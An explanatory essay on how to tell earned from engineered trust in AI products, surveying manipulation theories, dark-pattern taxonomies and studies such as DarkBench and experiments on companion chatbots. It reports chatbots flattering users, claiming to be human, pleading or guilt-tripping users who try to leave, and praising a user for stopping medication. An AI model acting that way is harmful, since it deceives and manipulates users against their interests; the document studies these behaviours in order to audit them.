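# Earned and engineered trust in AI: how to tell when design for trust becomes manipulation

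## Trust, trustworthiness and manipulation

Trust in an AI system is a user's willingness to rely on what the system says or does without checking it. People ask chatbots about rashes, leases, investments and loneliness, and most of them have no practical way to check most of the answers. They rely instead on trust cues, which are features that users take as signs of trustworthiness, such as a calm voice, a confident tone, a memory of last week's conversation, a row of citations or a human name. Some cues come with a product that is accurate and designed in the user's interest, but others would work just as well in a product that was neither. Regulators, auditors and designers who have to judge a product need a way to tell the two kinds apart.

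### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are different things, though everyday speech often blurs them. Trust is the user's attitude. Trustworthiness is how far the system and the company behind it deserve that trust, both in accuracy and in whose interests they serve. Reliance is behavior, such as following advice. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. She might do that because the clinic is busy, even if she doubts the system. A colleague might report great trust on a questionnaire and still recheck every scan. Survey scores are therefore poor evidence of what users do.

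*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI model as believing that it will keep to some "contract", meaning a particular thing the person expects of it, and accepting that she is vulnerable if it fails. The paper uses "reliance" more narrowly, only for tools to which nobody attributes intent, such as a stool. On this definition, trust requires something at stake. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score runs the risk that the applicant defaults. A volunteer who labels easy sentences with a model's help risks nothing, so asking her whether she trusts the model doesn't measure trust. Trust is also always trust to do something in particular, so nobody can say whether a chatbot is trustworthy without specifying the task. The paper quotes the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would cope with simple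 documents and just as sure that it would crash on long ones.

### Calibrated, warranted and earned trust

The usual standard for good trust goes back to a 2004 paper by Lee and See on trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 cooking questions right and 60 of 100 questions about drug interactions. A calibrated user relies on its cooking advice but checks its answers about drug interactions. A user who trusts it equally on both is miscalibrated, even if her average level of trust is about right. Trusting a system more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it less than it deserves leads to disuse.

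Calibration compares how much people trust a system with how trustworthy it is, but the two can match by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who trusts a model with a polished interface. Polish and accuracy often go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if the polish produces her trust, that trust is unwarranted, and it would stay the same if someone quietly made the model worse. Trust produced by the model's performance should fall. They point to a study of a clinical tool in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

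Under Jacovi and colleagues' formal definition, a person's trust that a model will keep a contract is warranted if changing the model's ability to keep it could, in theory, change her trust. By this definition, even an excellent model can attract unwarranted trust. Such trust does no harm, at least for now, but the user's reason for it is unrelated to the model's quality. Jacovi and colleagues sometimes use "calibrated" and "warranted" interchangeably, and this case is a good reason to distinguish them.

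Trust in an AI system is earned to the extent that the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that it would fall if the system became less trustworthy. This can happen directly, because users notice mistakes, or indirectly, because the cues they rely on change when the product gets worse. Trust is engineered to the extent that it comes from cues the company can set however it likes, so that it would persist even if the system became less trustworthy.

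The route through *C* means that no type of feature is inherently engineered. An inaccurate system can easily produce a citation that looks scholarly, but it is much harder for it to produce one that leads to a source supporting the claim. A confident tone is evidence of accuracy only if the system drops it when it is probably wrong. Even a track record can mislead, because high test scores support trust only if the test resembles the use. A chatbot's excellent marks on medical exams may show little about how it handles a frightened person.

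Borrowing Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust calls for two cautions. First, their definition covers only a model's capabilities. They set aside trust in the developer as trust between people, to which they think the definition does not apply. Earned trust, as used here, also covers the company's loyalties. This extension seems defensible because we can still ask, for example, whether users would trust a shopping assistant less if it began to favour sellers who paid for placement, though this is harder to answer because users rarely see such arrangements. Second, an auditor will seldom find a product whose trust is all earned or all engineered. The test that Jacovi and colleagues suggest, which is to change the system's trustworthiness and see how far trust moves, measures the degree to which trust is earned.

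Engineered trust in a good product can become harmful when the product changes. A user who trusts an assistant because of its voice will go on trusting it after an update has made it worse, or after the company has started selling placement in its recommendations.

### Why designing for trust can be good

Designing for trust can still be worthwhile, because people also lose out when they distrust a reliable system. A doctor who ignores a sound warning deprives herself and her patient of whatever accuracy it would have added. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation of its behaviour then shows that it is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others. The model's accuracy has not changed, but the loan officer now knows when to believe it. The explanation is a designed trust cue, and the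 trust it produces in the model's scores for some applicants is earned. The distrust it produces for the remaining applicants is also earned, and Jacovi and colleagues consider it equally desirable.

Leaving a reliable system looking shabby and evasive helps nobody, and human traits can also have honest uses. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, are wary of humanlike design because they think it misleads people about what machines are. But they allow that an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" might be justifiable if the sense of company helps people keep going.

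### Three accounts of manipulation

Trust can be engineered without manipulation, which is a way of influencing someone that usually implies wrongdoing. A handsome typeface, for example, may produce a little engineered trust without anyone wanting to call it manipulation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues that the concept of manipulation needs rethinking because AI, algorithms and social media have made it so easy to lead people into giving up their time and money. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition they choose affects which cases count as manipulative.

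On one view, manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk (2021) rejects this view in *(Online) manipulation*, but credits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) with its most forceful statement for the digital world. They hold that a manipulator influences people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if they tried. A persuader offers reasons or incentives and a coercer removes every acceptable alternative, but in both cases the target knows what is going on. The view fits the common image of the manipulator as a puppeteer and clearly distinguishes manipulation from coercion.

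Klenk objects that manipulation is often open. In a case he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing. Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has yielded to a bad reason, and that the decision is still hers. Intuitions differ on that. Klenk's stronger argument is that if influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator once the customer notices, although he has done nothing differently. Governments that accept the view may also try to educate the public when they ought to restrain the salesman.

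*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines a statement or action as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein argues that such manipulation is an affront to autonomy and dignity, and that it tends to serve the manipulator's welfare at the target's expense. It can involve secrecy but doesn't have to. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) takes a closely related view and treats covert influence as a common form of manipulation. Sunstein's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice* lists stirring up emotions alongside hiding crucial information and burying terms in fine print. The definition's weakness is the word "sufficiently". A shouted "Look out!" engages no deliberation, yet nobody objects to it. How much reflection a choice deserves is a value judgement, so people who share Sunstein's definition can still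 disagree about whether a particular screen or sentence is manipulative.

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. An actor manipulates someone when the actor (a) aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and (b) disregards whether the method reveals to her whatever reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it. Even if she has excellent reasons, the influence is manipulative unless the actor chose the method because it would show them to her. In Klenk's example, the push notifications of the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if the designers, aiming for engagement, would have chosen them even if they had revealed no reason to be mindful. (Klenk's text states this test the wrong way round, but his definition leaves no doubt about what he means.) On this account a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulative, and parents of small children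 manipulate them constantly. Klenk accepts that breadth because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

### One case under all three accounts

Suppose a companion chatbot tells every new user that it is an AI. Weeks later, one user writes that she is thinking of cancelling her subscription, and the chatbot replies, "I care about you."

The disclosure reveals what is talking but not why that sentence appears at that moment. On the hidden-influence view, the company has manipulated her if it found that the phrase keeps subscribers and she has no easy way of learning this. If she knows that companion apps sell affection by monthly subscription, it has not manipulated her, however well the phrase works.

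Babel and colleagues cite Marchegiani's argument that people can keep applying human social norms to a chatbot even when they know it is one. Such a user could repeat the disclosure and still feel that leaving would hurt a friend, and it is hard to say whether she is "aware" of the influence. On Babel and colleagues' scale of anthropomorphic deception, a reminder like "I am just a robot" marks a low level and a claim to have emotions marks the highest. They would permit the highest level only in rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide. A product that gives the reminder and also claims emotions presumably belongs at the top. They treat the claim to have emotions as false, though they say in a footnote that they are agnostic about machine sentience. An auditor can mostly set aside the question of sentience and examine why the company has its product make the claim.

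Under Sunstein's test, whether a statement is manipulative depends on what the user is deciding. If she is deciding whether to keep paying for an AI, the choice is about money and time. An AI that tells her "I care about you" gives her no reason relevant to that choice and makes leaving feel cruel, so the statement looks manipulative even if she sees through it. If the AI says the same thing after she describes a bad day, when she has no decision to make, it is little more than politeness.

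For Klenk, whether the company acted manipulatively doesn't depend on her state of mind. If the company would have kept the line even though the line showed her no reason to stay, it acted manipulatively, and this is still true if she laughs and cancels.

In a different version of the case, the chatbot writes, "I care about you, and chest pain that spreads to your arm needs a doctor tonight." The designers added the opening words because people then read the rest. Klenk would not call this manipulation, because the designers chose the method to convey a reason. Sunstein probably wouldn't either. On a strict reading of the hidden-influence view, it is manipulation, because the user doesn't know that the designers chose the opening to hold her attention.

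The model may also have picked up the line in training, without anyone writing it. Klenk suspects that machines cannot aim to reveal reasons, which would make all their influence careless by default. He relies on a 2018 claim that AI systems cannot comprehend causality, which is a shaky premise for current models. It seems safer to ask why the company kept the line after learning about it.

The three accounts thus require different evidence: what users understood, what choice they faced when the cue appeared, and what the company's records show about its motives. If a design counts as manipulation on all three accounts, the word is fairly safe to use. If the accounts disagree, it is better to say which account is being used.

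### Dark patterns

Regulators more often use the term "dark patterns", which comes from web design. A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is a design choice that steers users into acting against their interests or intentions. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something or signing up. His twelve types included bait-and-switch, in which the user sets out to do one thing and a different, unwanted thing happens, and confirmshaming, which guilts the user into opting in.

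Not everyone defines dark patterns that way. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed 20 academic papers together with legislation and regulators' reports, and found 19 different definitions. Eight gave no role to the designer, and ten mentioned neither a benefit to the service nor a harm to the user. Some authors' examples did not fit their own definitions. For example, Brignull spoke of tricks, but confirmshaming doesn't trick users, because they can see the guilt trip in the button's wording. This is the same objection Klenk raised, applied here to dark patterns.

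Mathur and colleagues sorted the known patterns by six attributes. Four of them concern the choices on offer:

- asymmetric designs make one option harder to take than another;
- restrictive designs remove options;
- designs with disparate treatment disadvantage one group of users;
- covert designs conceal how they steer.

The other two concern information. Deceptive designs create false beliefs, for example with a countdown timer that resets at zero. Information-hiding designs delay or obscure information the user needs, such as a fee that appears on the last page. Researchers drew up this list with shopping pages and consent banners in mind. A chatbot's warmth doesn't remove options or hide fees, so it fits the list only loosely, perhaps as deceptive or covert. Later taxonomies add categories for conversation.

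Mathur and colleagues offer four answers to what makes these designs wrong, and find a weakness in each. First, a pattern may reduce an individual's welfare through lost money, privacy or attention, but it is hard to fix a baseline for her welfare when all marketing shapes preferences to some degree. Second, it may harm people collectively, for instance by weakening competition, but then someone has to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. Third, it may defeat the purpose of a regulation. This is the easiest answer to measure, but its moral force depends on whatever justified the regulation. Fourth, it may undermine autonomy, a concern in nearly all of the literature. But this answer covers almost every pattern, along with much persuasive advertising that most people tolerate, and it assumes that people choose more deliberately than most do when they are busy.

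One of the collective harms is that people stop trusting honest companies too. Shoppers who have seen enough fake scarcity messages learn to ignore them all, and then miss genuine deals from honest retailers. Similarly, users could stop believing an AI product that reliably indicates when it is uncertain if enough rival products only sound candid.

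## Finding the features that invite trust

An assessor can't test whether trust in a product is earned until she knows which features the trust might come from, so she starts by listing them. The practical way to do this is to use the product as a customer would. She reads the advertisements, signs up, has the kinds of conversation the company sells the product for, comes back the next day and again some weeks later, and finally tries to leave. She records anything that might make a user more willing to believe the product's answers. She also notes the exact wording, the date and the model version, because a chatbot may later answer the same question differently.

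Liao and Sundar (2022) distinguish three conclusions a user might draw from a trust cue in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*: that the system is capable, that its makers mean well, or that it works in a sound way. It helps to write down which of these each cue suggests. A gentle voice, for instance, may suggest good intentions, but it isn't evidence that the system's advice about drug interactions is correct. Liao and Sundar leave out trust in the company itself, so an assessor has to add cues for that, such as a familiar brand.

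Liao and Sundar draw their account of how cues work from older research on websites. People sometimes weigh the content carefully, but when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation, they fall back on rules of thumb, which cues trigger. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar cite, people judging a website mentioned its appearance more often than any other feature. An assessor can find out which rules a product's users apply by asking a few of them to think aloud as they use it.

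### Four groups of cues

Presentation covers whatever the company puts around the conversation: a name, a face, a voice, badges, and claims of expertise or neutrality. A badge from a body that audited the system triggers what Liao and Sundar call the authority heuristic, where users adopt the authority's opinion as their own. Some people also apply a "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are more reliable than humans, and a claim of neutrality appeals to that belief. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), describe a user who noticed that Google's Gemini had been quietly complimenting her and asked it why. Gemini claimed neutrality and complimented her again: "I'm being totally objective; you're just genuinely good."

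The manner of the replies also matters, since warmth suggests goodwill and confidence suggests knowledge. Flattery leads users to infer that the system has assessed them or their work favourably. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed a woman who had told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. The chatbot described this as a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see it as a strength. Liao and Sundar's worked example is an app that checks medical symptoms, so an assessor will learn more about these cues from later studies of chatbots.

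Evidence cues are the citations, explanations, percentages and displayed reasoning (the working that some models show before an answer). Liao and Sundar report that users tend to assume that a system that explains itself is capable, without weighing the explanation's content, and tend to read numbers as a sign of intelligence. Many hyperlinks can also make an answer seem thorough before anyone has opened one. These cues deserve more care than the others because they can be good evidence. For example, a user who reads an explanation can learn from it when to doubt the answer.

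Continuity features, chiefly memory and unprompted messages, make a product seem to know its user. A user whose assistant remembers her divorce may infer that its advice suits her case, or that it has her interests at heart. An unprompted message may give her the impression that someone was thinking of her. Memory can also put people off. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, an interview study by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), several participants thought a chatbot "crossed the line" when it drew personal conclusions from what they had told it earlier.

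For each entry the assessor can then apply the three conditions that Liao and Sundar set for a "warranted" cue. The company must use the cue truthfully, the cue must bear on the system's trustworthiness, and it must lead the intended users to trust the system about as much as they should. She can often judge the first two at her desk, but the third takes an experiment. Liao and Sundar also favour "expensive" cues, such as certification by an established review board, because a company with a poor product would struggle to produce them. They admit that this favours big companies over small ones. Even so, the list should have a column for how hard each cue would be to fake.

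### A checklist of 37 patterns

Working from a blank page, an assessor will miss things. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington, name 37 patterns to look for. They began with older technology. First they collected the dark patterns that researchers had already named in websites, games, social networks and other products. They dropped those that made no sense for a chatbot and worked out what each of the rest would look like in one. Then they looked for early evidence, in press reports and by trying out prompts themselves, and sorted the patterns into five groups. One pattern from each gives the flavour:

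- Data and memory exploitation includes "Just Between You and Us", a false suggestion that a chat is private. Asked to promise not to pass on a secret, Meta AI answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul."
- Informationally misleading design includes "Unrealistic Product Presentation". The companion app Replika offers new users "a companion that truly cares".
- User autonomy compromised for engagement includes "Gamification", such as Replika's rewards for logging in on consecutive days.
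- False social and emotional connection includes "Playacting", as when a companion chatbot discusses what it liked about a film it "watched".
- Incentivized and coercive monetization includes "Fake Social Proof". Replika advertises that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", while smaller text puts everyone who has joined at 10 million.

(The summary table at the back has 33 rows, because four of them pair two names.)

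Joshi and colleagues started from old patterns and applied them to new products, so their taxonomy lists what could happen, and some entries have more evidence than others. They write that they have not yet seen a chatbot make users pay to avoid losing something they already have, and that they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments. They call their examples "indicative" because another session might produce a different reply. Several patterns, such as making an account hard to delete, may harm users without being trust cues.

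Some examples are also arguable. Under "Privacy Zuckering", prompting people to share more than they intended, the report shows ChatGPT and Claude responding to a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions and the user's budget. An interior decorator would ask the same questions. Joshi and colleagues concede that such questions can be helpful and worry more about persistent ones. So when a feature matches a name in the taxonomy, the assessor has reason to investigate further but not yet enough for a finding.

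### Automated tests

Trying prompts by hand is slow, and one screenshot is weak evidence of how common a behaviour is. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) automated the testing. They described six patterns, wrote prompts to elicit each one, and had language models write more in the same style, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, all from 2024 or earlier. Three of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged whether each reply showed the pattern.

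| Pattern | What the user does in the prompt | Average rate, GPT-4o as judge | Lowest and highest model, GPT-4o as judge | Average rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Asks which chatbot or AI company is best | 29% | Mistral 7B 1%, GPT-4 64% | 15% |
| User retention | Seeks friendship or emotional support | 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41%, Llama 3 70B 97% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | Asks for agreement with a dubious belief | 13% | Claude 3 Opus 1%, Mistral 7B 32% | 4% |
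| Anthropomorphism | Asks about the model's feelings, tastes or past | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1%, Mixtral 8x7B 76% | 18% |
| Harmful generation | Asks for harmful content | 55% | Claude 3 Opus 15%, Mistral 7B 86% | 56% |
| Sneaking | Asks for an opinion to be rephrased or summarised | 79% | GPT-4o 52%, two Gemini 1.5 models 94% | 49% |

Dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies as judged by GPT-4o, and averages for single models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. For the same replies, the rate was 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranking of the models varied less between judges than the overall rate did, since all three gave the four Claude models the lowest averages. Two of the categories counted, harmful generation and sneaking, are not trust cues in themselves, and without them GPT-4o's average falls to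 about 39%.

Kran and colleagues checked the judges against three human annotators on 1,680 examples. On harmful content, judges and humans agreed almost perfectly. On sycophancy, Gemini matched the humans 89% of the time, but sycophancy was so rare in these replies that a judge could be right most of the time by nearly always answering "no". Gemini's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.27. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.73 on sycophancy but 0.44 on brand bias. An assessor who uses an automated judge should therefore check a sample by hand for each pattern.

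The scores should be read alongside the prompts. In a typical retention prompt, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and says she could "really use a friend". A friendly reply can count as a dark pattern, because the judges are told to check whether the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship. Llama's 97% therefore measures how readily it acts as a friend when someone asks for one, not how often it pushes friendship on users who came for something else. Kran and colleagues describe the prompts as adversarial and say that some dark patterns are to be expected in response.

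DarkBench also stops after one reply. ImpactBench, a newer benchmark from a team led by the MIT Media Lab and other research groups, uses whole conversations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, it has 809 metrics, 460 for behaviours that help users and 349 for behaviours that harm them. Each metric has three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A language model plays the user, with a hidden aim and certain moments it must bring about, and another model judges the transcript. Testing ten models this way produces 48,540 conversations.

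The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. Some of their lowest scores were for manner and continuity. In emotional conversations, they avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time, and avoided pet names and endearments 13.3% of the time. Some failures appeared only after several turns. One model would have passed a test of its first reply, which gave a balanced framework for thinking about a job offer, but it told the user to turn the offer down when the user pressed for a definite answer.

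Judging these behaviours is also difficult. The majority view of outside experts matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases, but on some metrics the experts barely agreed with one another. More runs won't settle this disagreement, because the experts differ over what the behaviour is. The MIT Media Lab team also says the scores come from stress tests and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

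Both benchmarks test models, but the assessor is judging a product. The company's hidden instructions, the memory feature and the buttons on the screen can all change what users experience, so she should run the relevant prompts through the product itself. Even a long simulated conversation is short compared with the months one person can spend talking to a companion chatbot. Hiniker and colleagues got closer to real use by collecting the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and by interviewing people in romantic relationships with AI. One interviewee had noticed that arguments with her chatbot used up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay". Another described a companion that would say "Don't abandon me" in cheerful chats, more often than the user liked. Because a single line like that could pass for a quirk, an assessor who wants to find such habits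 needs real histories, which users have to agree to share, or test accounts that she uses for weeks.

### What users notice

Shi and colleagues tested how well users can tell which chatbot features are influencing them. They drew up 11 manipulative patterns from earlier research and from 482 reported incidents involving chatbots. For each pattern, they wrote a short scenario with two replies to the same request, one with the pattern and one without. In one scenario, the user asks what colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps with prices. Thirty-four regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 read the pairs in video interviews and said whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

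Most participants spotted the blatant cases. Of the 34, 31 noticed the product recommendations and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to needlessly long replies, and only 17 to excessive flattery. People mistook praise for politeness and thought long replies were thorough. Some were focused on the task and paid little attention to how the AI answered. Others assumed that the AI knew better than they did. One participant, shown an AI's estimate that she was in the top 1 or 2% for intelligence, said she would immediately assume it was right.

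In the most worrying scenario, a user said he had stopped taking his medication and felt he was on a spiritual path, and the chatbot said it was proud of him. One participant found this "heart-warming" until she read the other reply, which urged him to see a doctor. She then felt deceived, but most users never see a second reply to compare with the first.

The recognition figures are probably too high for everyday life. The interviewers asked about manipulation directly and explained any pattern a participant missed before moving on, so by the third or fourth scenario participants knew what to look for. The paper also reports conflicting totals. It says participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases, which would be about nine of the 11 each, but it gives the average as about 7.5. Perhaps the larger figure includes people who saw the pattern only after the explanation. The counts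 for single patterns are safer to use, though the sample is small and young.

When half the participants take flattery for ordinary courtesy, they may be missing something, or the researchers may have labelled ordinary courtesy as flattery. Even people who recognised a pattern preferred the reply that contained it 18% of the time. It is obvious whether the participants or the researchers are right about the medication scenario, but much less clear for a long-winded answer about a coding bug. The study still gives an assessor good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a product has no such cues.

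### Cues that are simply false

Most entries on the list will need further testing, but a few can be settled straight away. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips recorded how seven chatbots replied in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. Pi answered that it was an AI. On the companion service Nastia, one chatbot said it was "not quite human", while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". A chatbot on Nomi replied, "I definitely think I'm human." One on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human, since it was supposed to be a time traveller, and two on Character.ai also claimed to be human.

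Checking whether a confident tone matches accuracy takes work, but a chatbot's claim to be human is false however good the product is, so it fails Liao and Sundar's condition of truthfulness at once. Role-play complicates this a little. One of the Character.ai chatbots was playing Oscar Wilde, and a user who opens that chat presumably knows they aren't talking to him. But a user can become unsure in the middle of a story and ask in earnest whether the chatbot is human. The assessor should therefore ask this once in character and again after plainly stepping out of the story, and repeat both with fresh accounts, because Nastia's two chatbots gave opposite answers. Phillips's exchanges show that chatbots do claim to be human, but not how often they do or whether anyone believes them.

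For the remaining entries, the list contains only guesses about what users infer, and a cue that looks powerful may have no effect on them. With limited time, it makes sense to start with the cues that nearly every user encounters and that would do the most harm if they were misleading. In a health app, the tone of answers about medicines should come well before a badge on the settings page.

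## Measuring whether the features change what people do

To find out whether a cue on the list has any effect, an assessor can make two versions of the product that differ only in that cue, randomly assign users to each, and compare what the two groups do. If users chose their own version, the results could reflect differences between the users as well as the effect of the cue, because people who pick a warm chatbot probably differ from people who pick a terse one.

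She also needs a control group that uses a version without the features. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality, and they reported greater trust. But everyone had the sliders, so the trust may have come from the novelty or from spending an hour with the chatbot.

The assessor should measure what people do, such as accepting an offer, following advice or staying after saying goodbye, and not just a trust score. The assessor should also check for backlash. If users resent a cue enough to leave, the company has a commercial reason to drop it, and a regulator can perhaps focus on other cases.

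### An experiment on web pages

The best model for such a test predates today's chatbots. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz report two experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. In the first, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. They then read that the researchers had identified them and signed them up for a data protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee, which they could accept or decline. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their money was at stake, though nobody charged them.

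The experiment randomly varied how hard it was to say no. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who picked the second could decline only by stating that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began the same way, but people who declined then had to sit through up to three more screens with ten-second countdowns and confirm their refusal at the end.

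Strahilevitz (2022), in slides also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reports that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people shown the mild version and 42% of those shown the aggressive one. The last two figures fall to 25% and 37% if people who quit the survey partway through are counted as refusals.

The aggressive version provoked a backlash. About 11% of participants quit, 13% expressed anger (6% in the control group), and moods were clearly worse. In the mild version, only 1.5% quit, and anger and mood were about the same as in the control group. Strahilevitz calls the mild patterns the most insidious because they more than doubled acceptance of a plan of doubtful value while losing the seller almost no goodwill. Even in the aggressive version, the bad mood came entirely from people who had declined the plan, so a company that surveyed only its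 subscribers would have missed it.

The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual patterns in different combinations and also varied the price. Raising the monthly fee from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference to acceptance, which was 19.8% at the low price and 17.3% at the high one. Participants who saw the price only in small grey print were in a better mood than the control group. Half the sample also got a trick question about whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes and so accepted it, but only half of those people knew they had.

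Less educated people were more susceptible. Among those with a high-school diploma or less, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% in the control condition to 17.8%, while among graduates they raised it from 17.8% to 22%. The increase in percentage points was more than twice as large in the less educated group, but measuring it required a control group. An assessor who looked only at the manipulative version would have concluded that graduates were more vulnerable, because they accepted more often.

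### Keeping people in the conversation

A companion chatbot can make leaving harder with words alone. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to hold the user, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the behaviour is avoidable.

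In the experiment, researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, then told them to say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. To test for backlash, the researchers showed 1,137 other people one of the same replies (with a different control) and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app.

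| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100, separate sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Pleads that she needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
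| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell did, and the hint of one more thing worked best. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test on a nationally representative sample of 1,160, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. It produced about 16 times as many messages as the plain farewell, though the ratio is that large partly because people sent almost no messages after the plain farewell. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer.

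Some of the gap also comes from the set-up. "One more thing" invites a reply more than a plain farewell does, and a participant who typed "Sure what is it?" already counted as more engaged. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so these people hadn't decided to leave. Someone who has to be up at six might be harder to keep in the conversation, though she might be easier to keep if she has been talking to the same companion for a year.

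Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained part of the extra typing after all five tactics, but enjoyment explained none of it. People don't seem to have stayed because they liked it. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who assured a pleading Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

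The backlash figures resemble those for the web pages. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit the app, but the curiosity hook, the most effective tactic, did not. However, the control reply in this part of the study was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which might also have put some people off, so the hook could have looked worse against a friendlier control.

### Flattery, warmth and trust

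De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed, not whether they believed what the chatbot told them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on sycophancy and belief in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a model about a real quarrel from their own lives, and the model either validated or disapproved of what they had done.

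In the live conversations, people who talked to the validating model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, up to 62% and 28% respectively. Most of these outcomes are stated intentions, but Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

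Participants also trusted the validating model more. They rated its competence 6 to 8% higher, its integrity 6 to 9% higher, and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views. These ratings give companies a reason to leave the flattery in.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral arm, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model, which could have made people doubt themselves or lowered their trust in it by annoying them. The validating model in the live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so that arm at least resembles a product people could buy. An assessor would learn more by comparing the product as sold with a less flattering version of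 it.

There is much weaker evidence that a warm, humanlike manner raises trust in the same way. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also varied tone, making some replies friendly and personal and others neutral and machinelike. Tone had no overall effect on trust and didn't change how far the flattery shifted people's judgement of the quarrel.

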